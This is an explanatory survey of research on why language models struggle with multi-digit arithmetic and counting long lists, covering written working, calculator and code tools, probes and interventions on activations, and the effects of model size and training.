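Writing out its working lets a model split a difficult calculation into many easy steps. The model can read each value it has written in later passes instead of computing it again. This helps a lot with products and running totals, but on average it doesn't help models count identical items. Running code removes most addition errors, although a model can still use the tool wrongly or not at all.

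### One product, two ways

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe how each digit of a product depends on the digits of the two factors. If the digits are numbered from the right, starting at 0, the total for column k and the digit written there are

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10$$

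The sum collects the partial products that belong in the column, and the second term is the carry from the column to the right. For 347 × 468 = 162,396 this gives:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×6 + 4×8 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×4 + 4×6 + 3×8 = 76 | 7 | 83 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4×4 + 3×6 = 34 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
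| Ten thousands | 3×4 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that answers directly has to write the bottom row of the long multiplication first. Rounding helps with the first digits, since 350 × 470 is 164,500. But the thousands digit depends on eight of the nine partial products, and the model has to combine them without writing any of them down.

With written working, the same product becomes five short calculations:

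- 347 × 400 = 138,800
- 347 × 60 = 20,820
- 138,800 + 20,820 = 159,620
- 347 × 8 = 2,776
- 159,620 + 2,776 = 162,396

Each line needs only a one-digit multiplication or a sum of two numbers, and the last line contains the answer. Errors still compound, so a model that gets each line right 98% of the time gets all five right about 90% of the time.

Bai and colleagues compared two ways of training a two-layer model to multiply 4-digit numbers. When they trained it on problems and answers alone, it got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer model did no better. They trained another copy on problems with written steps, removing a few more steps in each round until only the answer was left. This copy got 100% right without writing any steps. Both models read and wrote numbers starting with the units digit, so having to start with the leading digit can't explain the failure.

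The successful model had learned to store partial products in its activations at earlier tokens and retrieve them in later passes, so multiplication doesn't strictly require written steps. But a model does need the intermediate values in some form. The model trained on answers alone didn't learn to compute them, and it learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle.

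### Running totals and moving objects

Written working helps most when each intermediate value can be matched to a specific place in the problem. In the running-sum test, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many lookups and additions a model could do in a single turn. Without written working, even the large model DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 had additional training, so its advantage over V3 doesn't come only from the written working.

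Dai and Fan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could track four objects through more swaps, and the median gain was a factor of 4.6. Counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

Their running-total task shows a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count only about 90 identical items, kept an exact total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most they tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. It could count 352 items but lost the total after 276 updates.

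### Counting with reasoning on and off

Dai and Fan tested 90 models with the reasoning setting on and off. They excluded 13 because the provider ignored the setting or the model produced no reasoning either way. Across the other 77, the median change in counting capacity with reasoning on was zero, though the median model used 224 times as many tokens.

Models varied widely around the median. Half of the changes were between −3 and +7 items, but capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. For models that ran out of tokens, the table shows the result with four times the token limit.

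| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 36 | 121 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 40 |

Many of the largest gains came from DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning. Gemma 4 26B had the largest loss because its reasoning used up the token limit on every list of more than 40 items.

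Only the two Qwen models in the table are known to be small. Qwen3 8B's gain of three items is within the normal variation between scans, and Qwen3.5 9B's loss of nine is near the edge of it. The evidence that reasoning doesn't help small models count is therefore weak, but neither result suggests a large benefit.

### Why not number the items?

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note in a running total, such as "after +7, the total is 43", identifies a particular update, whereas a note such as "20 so far" doesn't identify a particular "a".

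Explicit numbering ("1 a, 2 a, 3 a") helps models write a requested number of items. A model could also number items already in the text as it copies them, so that the last number is the answer. But the copy has to stop where the original row stops, and the numbers show how many items the model has copied, not how many remain.

In 247 of the 697 reasoning texts with wrong answers, the model counted its own output instead of the items in the prompt. In 96 of these it continued past the true end, and in 125 it stopped at a round total. In the other 26, it counted a copy that had gradually diverged from the original. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000".

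The copying test suggests that losing its place doesn't fully explain why Claude Sonnet 5 fails to count long rows. The model could copy about five times as many a's as it could count, so if it kept its place equally well while numbering them, it should be able to count much longer rows. Numbering may make copying harder by interrupting a simple repeated pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limits for copying and counting are much closer, so losing its place could explain more of its failure.

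Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised counting capacity, but they don't report testing one that tells the model to number every item. They call their evidence narrow because it comes from adding neutral text before the question and from switching reasoning on and off.

The reasoning texts are also an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. In 434 of the 697 texts, the final number doesn't follow from the visible working. This can also happen when the answer is correct. One model stopped counting at 93, then wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", which was right.

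A tester can check the explanation by replacing the identical letters with different words. A note such as "20: lamp" then identifies a place in the list, so reasoning should help more. In the enumeration study, GPT-5 made no errors on sequences of varied items, which fits this prediction.

Recording the number of reasoning tokens is also useful, because a sudden jump is a sign that the count may be wrong, even if the answer is worded confidently. Token use grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list up to a model's counting capacity. Just beyond that capacity, one model's median use jumped from 1,400 to 21,000 tokens.

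### Teaching small models to show their working

Written working helps only if the model can do each step. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models of about 50 million parameters to write out the steps of all four basic operations. For 983 × 43, one model split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and got all six partial products right. It then had to add them in a single step:

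36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9

The model wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal identifies this final sum as the main point of failure, based on reading the model's working. This fits the earlier results for much larger models, since Gemma-7B could reliably add two three-digit numbers but could almost never add six. Adding the products one at a time, starting with 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, should therefore help, but Kasliwal hasn't tested this.

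The model got none of 25 multiplication problems right under strict marking. On another set of 1,000 problems it got 11.2% right, which fell to 2.5% with further training. Sampling may explain part of the failure, because Kasliwal tested the models at temperature 1, and one badly sampled token can make a long calculation wrong.

Division improved when Kasliwal changed the layout of the working. The model had to guess large parts of the quotient in the earlier layout, but in the new one it finds one digit at a time, as in school long division. For 3,024 ÷ 6, it divides 30 by 6 to get 5, brings down the 2, which is less than 6 and so gives 0, then brings down the 4 to make 24, which gives 4. The quotient is 504. Accuracy on the same 25 division problems rose from 4% to 56%, although the order of the training material also changed. On a larger test, the model correctly answered 86.7% of problems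 with a one-digit divisor but only 9.4% of those with a two-digit divisor.

The models didn't extend what they had learned to longer numbers. They correctly answered more than 90% of sums with up to three digits, the longest in their training, but none of the 486 sums with four digits. The tokeniser may have contributed, because it splits four-digit numbers irregularly.

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on GASING, a left-to-right Indonesian teaching method. To add 347 and 285, one first adds the hundreds digits, 3 + 2 = 5. The tens digits add up to 12, which turns the 5 into 62. The units digits also add up to 12, which turns 62 into 632. This suits a language model because it can write a corrected total at each step instead of predicting every carry in advance.

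After training on 90,000 worked examples, the model correctly answered more than 80% of 10,000 new problems across the four operations, with numbers of up to three digits. Early in training, it followed the right procedure but often got the small calculations within it wrong. Accuracy rose from below 10% to about 60% as the model got better at these calculations.

The model did better than several larger general-purpose models. But Lumbantobing and Situngkir don't compare it with an identical model trained on the usual right-to-left method. Their result shows that a very small model can learn short arithmetic from written working, but not that GASING is a better method.

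### Sums that avoid the count

A model can sometimes solve a problem by an easier method than the tester intended. To measure counting, Patil and colleagues asked models to add the same number repeatedly, as in 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7, with 5 to 300 terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku got every length right, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms on. Patil and colleagues suggest that Claude multiplied the number by how many times it appeared, but they infer this from the scores and don't show any of Claude's working.

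Multiplication avoids the long addition, but the model still needs the number of terms. It might count them, estimate the number or guess a round one. The test makes guessing too easy because every length above 25 is a round number (60, 100, 150, 200 and 300). GPT-4o Mini failed at the lengths around 100 but scored 100% at 100, which would be expected if it favored that number.

The 0.5% tolerance from the multiplication test also applies to counting, so with 200 or more terms, a model can be off by one and still pass. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that Claude counted exactly.

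The control problems were meant to separate counting from arithmetic, but they use powers instead of the matching multiplication. A better control for a sum of 47 sevens is 47 × 7. If the model gets this right but the long sum wrong, it probably miscounted the terms. The wrong answer can also show how many terms the model counted. For example, 322 is 46 × 7, which suggests that the model missed one term. An answer that isn't a multiple of 7 suggests an arithmetic error.

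### What can go wrong with a tool

A program adds long numbers exactly, so a model that can run one only has to use it correctly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program for the sum, so its accuracy didn't drop steeply on long numbers as the other models' did. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result into its answer.

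A model may not call a tool because of how the prompt is worded. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could calculate directly or call a calculator. A Gemma 3 model never called the calculator under the prompt written for Qwen3 models, so the Gemma models needed a different prompt. A tester who sees no calls should therefore try another wording before concluding that the model can't use a calculator.

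*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests when models choose to call a calculator, using problems of increasing size, from 20 + 20 to products of numbers with 10 or more digits. A model uses the calculator sensibly if it calls it for the large products but not for 20 + 20.

The model can also pass the wrong data to the tool. If it copies 52,714 + 37,288 as 52,714 + 37,228, the program correctly returns 89,942, and the mistake looks like an arithmetic error. The risk is greater with long lists. In Dai and Fan's copying test, the rows that models passed to the tool were wrong beyond a few hundred items, so even a correct program would have counted the wrong list. Letting the program read the original text from a file or variable avoids this problem.

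Small models may gain less from tools that require them to write a program. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) compares writing a program with working in text on medical calculations. Writing a program was clearly better with a 32-billion-parameter model, but with a 7-billion-parameter model the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A calculator that accepts a plain expression may suit a small model better, since it requires no programming.

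### What a test with tools measures

Giving a model tools changes what each of the four tasks measures:

| Task | Without tools | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting pi | recalling stored digits | writing a program for pi and copying its output |
| Counting to 100 | adding one each time and stopping | writing a loop |
| Counting items in a list | keeping track of the total | passing the list to the program intact |
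| Adding long numbers | aligning digits and carrying | copying the numbers and the result |

Testing a model without tools shows what it can do by itself, while testing it with tools is more useful for predicting whether a finished product will give the right answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) does both, running the same tasks without tools, with a calculator, with code, with web search and with all three together.

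For each problem, a tester should record whether the model called the tool, what it passed in, what the tool returned and what the model finally answered. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) uses the label "tool ignored" for cases where the program's result was right but the model's final answer was wrong. Without the record, a tester can't tell such a case from a failed calculation.

Hosted models can use tools without showing it. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using a tool. A small model running on the tester's own computer can't use a tool unless the software provides one, so the tester can be sure whether the test allowed tools.

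## Whether the model holds the right count but does not say it

A model can give a wrong total because its activations never contained the exact count, or because a later step failed to turn that count into the right token. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers examine the activations. They usually find an accurate count for short lists, even when the answer is wrong, but only a rough one for longer lists. Some of that imprecision may come from how they measure the count.

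### Three ways to examine the activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat c = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and ĉ is the predicted count. Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant b to fit one set of lists, then test the formula on others. If ĉ rounds to the right total on new lists, the activations contain the count in an accessible form. This doesn't prove that the model uses the count, because the researchers chose the weights.

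A probe that reads thousands of activations can fit almost any labels when there are only a few dozen different counts. Dai and Fan therefore tested their probes on counts they had left out of the fitting. Another control is to shuffle the labels, after which a sound probe should do no better than chance.

Many studies report R², the share of the variation in the counts that the probe explains. Even with a high R², the probe's errors can be too large for exact counting. The typical error is the standard deviation of the counts times √(1 − R²). For lists of 3 to 15 items, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of 0.84 items. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the probe's output gives the right count 45% of the time, compared with 82% at an R² of 0.99.

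Whether a probe finds the count can also depend on the type of probe. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) tested models that read images and text and found that a probe with a single numerical output was unreliable in the later layers, while linear probes that scored each possible count separately still worked. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the count is missing.

Another method, called the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would rank highest if it skipped the remaining layers. If the right digit ranks first in the middle of the network and a wrong one ranks first at the end, the layers in between probably changed the answer. If no sensible digit appears, the earlier layer may still hold the count in a form that later layers have yet to convert.

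Researchers can also change the model's activations and measure the effect on its answer. They can switch off part of a layer, shift the activations in a chosen direction, or copy in activations from a run on another list. If the change affects the answer more than a random change of the same size does, this is the best evidence that the model uses the information that was changed. But an edit that turns one wrong answer into another doesn't prove that a right answer was being suppressed.

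### A count stored on a curve

The most detailed account of how a model stores a count comes from a task that language models do well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks reliably. To do this, it has to track the number of characters since the last break, compare that number with the line width and work out whether the next word fits.

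Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep 150 neighboring counts apart without making the model's activations much larger. On a straight line, the model would need either very large activations or very small gaps between counts. Individual features of the network respond to overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider as the count rises.

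The model estimates how many characters are in the line so far instead of adding them up one by one. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, but probes trained to pick the exact count were still typically off by about five characters. The model represents the count and the line width as curves, and other heads compare them by rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other when the end of the line is near.

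Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. In one prompt, the line was already 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for another count in only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

An informal reproduction, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, found that several modern open model families also predict line breaks reliably, but even the largest version of GPT-2 predicts them poorly.

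### Evidence that the output step fails

For short lists, Ait Hou and colleagues give the best evidence that the correct count can be read from a model's activations when its answer is wrong. They used 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words and fitted probes to the last layer, at the position where the model starts its answer. The table shows how often each model answered correctly and, for the wrong answers, how often one probe recovered the true count and another recovered the number the model wrote.

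| Model | Model right | True count recovered | Written number recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 89.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 86.4% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 96.4% | 76.3% |

On lists of eleven words, Qwen 2.5 32B answered correctly 5% of the time, while the probe was right 85% of the time. With shuffled labels, the probes were right only about 7% of the time. Given the first digit of the answer, the model assigned a probability of 0.885 to "2" as the second digit and only 0.111 to the correct "1". In Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, the logit lens showed that the correct second digit ranked above the wrong one in the middle layers but below it in the late layers.

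Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a geometric explanation. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the sum of its weights times the matching activations. If the activations move at a right angle to the row for "7", the score of "7" doesn't change. Garcia compared the directions in which probes read the count with the rows for number tokens in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models of 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. The angles between them were at least 88 degrees (a cosine of at most 0.032), about as close to a right angle as those between random directions.

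To test this, Garcia retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B, a total of 36,864 parameters, and tested the model on questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. When the answer had to be one of the nine digits, retraining raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7%. When the model could use any tokens and write a whole reply, accuracy was 0%.

In all 600 baseline prompts, the most probable next token wasn't a digit. Much of the failure therefore came from not starting an answer rather than from choosing the wrong number. Tripling the size of the digit rows without changing their direction raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as when only digits were allowed.

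Training small adapters in the attention layers instead gave 83.1% accuracy in free replies, averaged over five training runs. The training included counting problems, so the model may have learned to count better rather than to express a count it already had.

The angle is also close to 90 degrees when the model counts well. Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of natural-language prompts in chat format correctly with a cosine of 0.015, so the angle alone can't explain the failures. A single count direction would also be a poor way to choose a digit, because the nine digit rows point in similar directions and their scores would rise or fall together.

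*The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) reports the same geometry for single-digit counts in six models. A small correction to the output layer restored accuracy by up to 80%. This supports the view that single-digit counts are available at the last layer, but the result doesn't extend to longer lists.

### A late layer that changes the answer

Another proposal is that a feed-forward part just before the output layer overwrites a correct count (Venkatesh, 2026, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*). Each layer of these models has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which transforms the activations at each position separately.

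The test list was the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. In the three failing models, the logit lens showed the wrong answer settling 85 to 93% of the way through the layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number was 12 before the feed-forward part of layer 14 and 8 after it.

That number was also 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the logit lens shows layer 14 replacing one fixed number with another, not the right count with a wrong one. The evidence for a correct count comes from the probe, which Venkatesh fitted to 13 lists, one for each length from 3 to 15. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's R² at the layer that settles the answer was 0.95, which is too low for rounding its output to give the exact count reliably over this range.

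Switching off the feed-forward part in the 1B model never turned a wrong answer into a right one. The answer changed from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words, and from the correct 8 to 7 for eight words. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the output of the corresponding part with its average over lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 words but not for 10, 12 or 15. The late layer affects the answer, but removing its contribution does not reliably restore the right count.

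*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found a similar late effect in letter counting, where the earlier layers hold the correct count and the final layers suppress it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer suppressed about 4% of the probability on average, the last layer's attention heads another 9%, and that layer's feed-forward part another 8%.

### Evidence that the count itself degrades

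A model's internal counts can also become less distinct from one another as they grow. Bai and Mehrotra's *Count Me If You Can* compared the average activations for different counts in two models of about 30 billion parameters. Neighboring averages were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low ones.

Crowding of this kind could cause many errors. If the activations scatter around each count's average with a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap between neighboring averages, choosing the nearest average gives the right count 95% of the time. With the same scatter, accuracy falls to 50% if the gap shrinks to a third of its original size, and to 26% if it shrinks to a sixth.

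But Bai and Mehrotra could still recover the count with a linear formula when the model answered wrongly. Suppressing feed-forward parts of the late layers also raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing accuracy on low counts. Their results suggest that the representation is more crowded and that a late step handles it badly.

Dai and Fan probed six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on rows of identical items, including counts at which the models' answers fail. For counts within a model's capacity, the probe's estimate at its best layer rounded to the right count 69 to 96% of the time. This rate fell by 20 to 50 percentage points between the earliest layer probed and the last.

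A perfect probe's estimate would rise by one for each added item. Just past the boundary, the estimate from the earliest layer rose by only 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose in all six models. No probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time just past the boundary, which was worse than the models' own answers. If an exact count had survived in the form these probes read, the probes should have done better than the models.

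### Which activations carry the count

Dai and Fan's interventions show that a count a probe can read from a model's activations isn't always the one the model uses. They moved the activations at the last token of the prompt along the probe's count direction, as if the row were longer or shorter. The answer almost never changed, even for rows the models could count. But when they copied all of the last layer's activations from a run on another row, the models gave the first token of that run's answer in every trial, even when the value along the probe's direction was restored to the original.

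This makes the angles near 90 degrees in Garcia's tests less surprising. A model can answer correctly without using the direction that a probe finds at the end of the prompt.

In three of the six models, the count does affect the answer earlier, at the positions of the items themselves. Shifting the count there in the middle layers also shifted the answer. In Gemma 4 26B, the answer moved by about half an item for each item of shift. Past the counting boundary, the effect almost disappeared in all three models. The edit had no clear effect on the other three at any layer tested, so their count may reach the answer by a route that the edit missed.

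Another experiment tested whether a model continues from a running count. For example, the activations of the last eight items in a row of 20 might be copied into a row of 12, and five new items added to the shorter row. A model that continues from the copied count should then answer 25, while one that recounts the text should answer 17. gpt-oss-20b gave the answer predicted from the copied count in 10 of 13 such tests. With slightly different settings, Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Writing a row's own activations back into it changed nothing.

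The late layers that produce the answer processed numbers in much the same way whether the model had counted them, copied them or looked them up. A general inability to output numbers therefore can't explain why counting fails. The problem more likely lies in the information those layers receive.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The two views rest on tests of different lengths, and mostly on different models:

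| Study | Parameters (billions) | Items counted | Main range of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | 0.4–14 | things named in a short text | 1–9 |
| Venkatesh | 1–7 | one repeated word | 3–15 |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | 14–72 | different words | 3–15 |
| Dai and Fan | 20–120 | identical items | up to about 25% past each model's capacity |

Dai and Fan probed models that can count a few dozen items, so even the longest rows they used had fewer than a hundred. Both views can be right if models keep a usable count in short lists and a less exact one in long lists. For small models, though, nearly all the direct evidence concerns counts of 15 or fewer.

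The loss past the boundary may also come partly from the probes. Dai and Fan fitted theirs to lengths that the models count correctly, then applied them to longer rows. Ait Hou and colleagues found that a probe applied this way can fail even where the count is readable. Their probe, fitted to lists of 3 to 10 words, got every list of 11 to 15 wrong and predicted about 9.9 on average for each length. But when they fitted the probe to every length except one between 11 and 14, it got more than 70% of the lists of the omitted length right.

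The difference could arise if the model represents the count along a curve, because a curve looks straight only over a short stretch. Researchers would have to fit probes to lengths on both sides of the boundary to find out whether the exact count is lost beyond it. Interventions only partly avoid this problem, because Dai and Fan also used activations from within the normal range to choose what to shift.

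The short-list results have a different weakness. Each word in Venkatesh's lists is one token, so every added word moves the end of the prompt by one position, and a probe may be reading that position instead of a count. The same is true of the common-word lists in Qwen, whose tokeniser gives each of these words one token. The count can be worked out from the position, but the model would still have to do this, and failing to do it is different from failing to output a count it already has.

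Dai and Fan separated the number of target items from the total length in a test that scattered the target items among others. The two then had largely independent directions in the activations. Probes came within one of the target count in 43 to 86% of trials, more often than the models' own answers did in four of the six models. The probes gave the exact count in only 19 to 29% of trials, more often than the models' answers in three models and less often in the other three. This is good evidence that the models hold a rough count they don't fully use, but not that they hold an exact one.

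### Can an edit restore the right answer?

If models with similar errors had the same fault in their late layers, one correction should help them all. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, where Qwen and Gemma 27B often give a nearby even number. They halved the output of the feed-forward part of one late layer and reversed its sign. To avoid picking a layer that worked by luck, they chose the layer using half of the errors and measured the result on the other half.

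The edit fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen, it fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The fix rate was much higher in an early trial on eight errors, with six fixed in Qwen and about 69% in Gemma.

Shifting the activations toward the average for the true count fixed more errors, up to 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma. The researchers had to supply the true count, so this isn't a usable repair. When they applied a similar shift to answers that Gemma had got right, its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 35%.

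Changing the prompt worked much better. When asked to list the items one by one before giving the total, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B correctly counted 98 to 100% of lists of 10 to 15 words, and OLMo 2 32B nearly as many. This doesn't settle whether the models already held the count, because writing out the list gives them a new way to work it out.

### Probing a small model

Probes need access to a model's activations, so testers outside the company that made the model can use them only if it is open. A useful test covers lengths on both sides of the model's counting boundary, with at least 40 different lists per length. Testers should fit the probe to lengths from the whole range, leaving out one length at a time for testing. Varying the amount of neutral text before each list prevents the probe from using the last token's position to predict the count.

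The most informative measure is how often the probe's rounded prediction is right when the model's answer is wrong, compared with the same rate when the labels are shuffled. *RepProbe* (2026), a study of models that count repeated actions in videos, gives a reason to probe the last layer. The output layer also applies a linear formula to that layer's activations, so any count a linear probe finds there is in a form an output layer could use.

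If the probe gives the correct count when the model's answer is wrong, the fault is probably in the output step. If the probe is typically off by one or two, the model may have only a rough count, but a probe that scores each count separately is worth trying first. Any attempted repair should also be tested on lists the model already counts correctly.

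## Whether size, architecture or training sets the limit

A small model has more than enough parameters to count 100 items or add two 10-digit numbers exactly, and no known theorem rules out either task at these lengths. Training is the more likely limit, because models seldom learn a procedure that works on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Architecture also matters because it affects which procedures they learn.

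### How much size helps

Larger models usually count further. In Dai and Fan's counting-capacity test, the rank correlation between total parameters and capacity is 0.69 across the 103 models whose size is public. The table shows how capacity changes within model families, with reasoning turned off in models that have that setting.

| Family | Capacity by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 2; 3B: 24; 8B: 21; 70B: 16 |
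| Gemma 3 | 4B: 20; 12B: 32; 27B: 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B: 12; 72B: 27 |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 25; 32B: 22; 235B: 45 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 35; 27B: 40; 122B: 51; 397B: 72 |

Qwen3.5 397B has 42 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B but only about twice the counting capacity. At that rate, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to count to 100. Qwen3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion, has a capacity of only 70, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, has 54. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, has a capacity of 12 without reasoning, less than half that of Qwen3 8B.

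Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Among the 53 models with published figures for both total parameters and parameters used per token, counting capacity has a correlation of 0.65 with the total but only 0.16 with the number used per token. More computation per token therefore doesn't seem to explain why larger models count further.

In the enumeration study by Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, accuracy rose from about 10% for Llama 3B to 24% for Llama 70B, and the average error fell from over 200 to about 70. Part of this improvement is unrelated to counting, because the 70B model gave a usable answer in 93% of trials and the 3B model in only 76%. Among usable answers, accuracy rose from about 13% to 26%. Errors were capped at 512, so an average of 70 could result if 12% of replies ran on and reached the cap while the others missed by an average of 10.

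The targets were multiples of ten up to 100, so a model that counted correctly up to 25 and failed beyond that would get two of the ten right, or 20%. A model with an accuracy of 0.24 could therefore still count short sequences quite reliably.

### Perfect at 20 and wrong at 100

Some small models score much higher on shorter lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models how many items were in lists of up to 20. The prompt included three solved examples, and the models answered without reasoning. Accuracy was 78% at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

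This is consistent with the failures at 100 items. Qwen3.5 9B has a counting capacity of 35 in Dai and Fan's test, so it should be nearly perfect at 20 items and almost always wrong at 100. Larger models have a higher capacity, and an increase of only a few items can take a model family from unreliable to perfect on a test with a fixed length.

A correct total also doesn't mean that the model can find each item. Extra size helped mainly when positions were counted from the start of the list. In lists of 20, the 2-billion-parameter model found the item at a given position from the start 23% of the time, and Qwen3.5 9B did so 84% of the time. When positions were counted from the end, the figures were 6% and 16%.

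### Size, training data and release date

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. In the enumeration study, the 3B Llama model comes from release 3.2, the 8B from 3.1 and the 70B from 3.3. Developers change the training data and methods between releases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Counting capacity depends heavily on factors other than size. Among models of similar size, it rose from 12 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for Qwen3.5 9B. This increase is larger than the one from 7 to 72 billion parameters within Qwen 2.5. Newer generations don't always bring a clear gain, though. The 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 have capacities of 40, 43 and 38, which are too close to rank.

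Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, compared four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on counting how often an item occurs in a sequence. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, though all four got worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute the smaller errors to a larger share of code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems in the better models' training. This is plausible, but the models also differ in design and tokenisation.

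Training the same model further is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues trained small adapters for Qwen3.5-4B on questions about positions in lists, then tested it on Python list expressions it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 71%, and from 17% to 71% on expressions that index from the end of a list. The model's size and basic design hadn't changed, so they can't have caused most of the original failure. The researchers didn't run the same experiment on long counts, so this is evidence only about finding positions.

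### Why averaging blurs a total

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers combine attention heads with feed-forward parts. An attention head gives each token a weight and takes a weighted average of information from the tokens. The weights sum to 1, so the average reflects proportions rather than totals.

An attention head that weights all tokens equally produces the same average for "a a b b" and "a a b b a a b b", because half the tokens in each are a's, even though the second sequence has twice as many. Yehudai and colleagues show that a transformer with no information about position can't count tokens in sequences of varying length.

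Rows of identical items make this worse. Without position information, every token in a row of a's averages over identical tokens, so all the a's have the same activations in every layer. Real models add a position code that marks each token's place, but each further item still changes an equal-weight average less than the one before. The 11th item contributes 1/11 of the average and the 101st only 1/101. Dai and Fan cite Barbero and colleagues (2024), who attribute counting and copying errors to activations becoming too similar in this way.

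Repetition can't fully explain the counting errors, because varied sequences were only slightly easier to count in the enumeration study. In Dai and Fan's tests, counting one kind of item scattered among others was harder than counting identical items.

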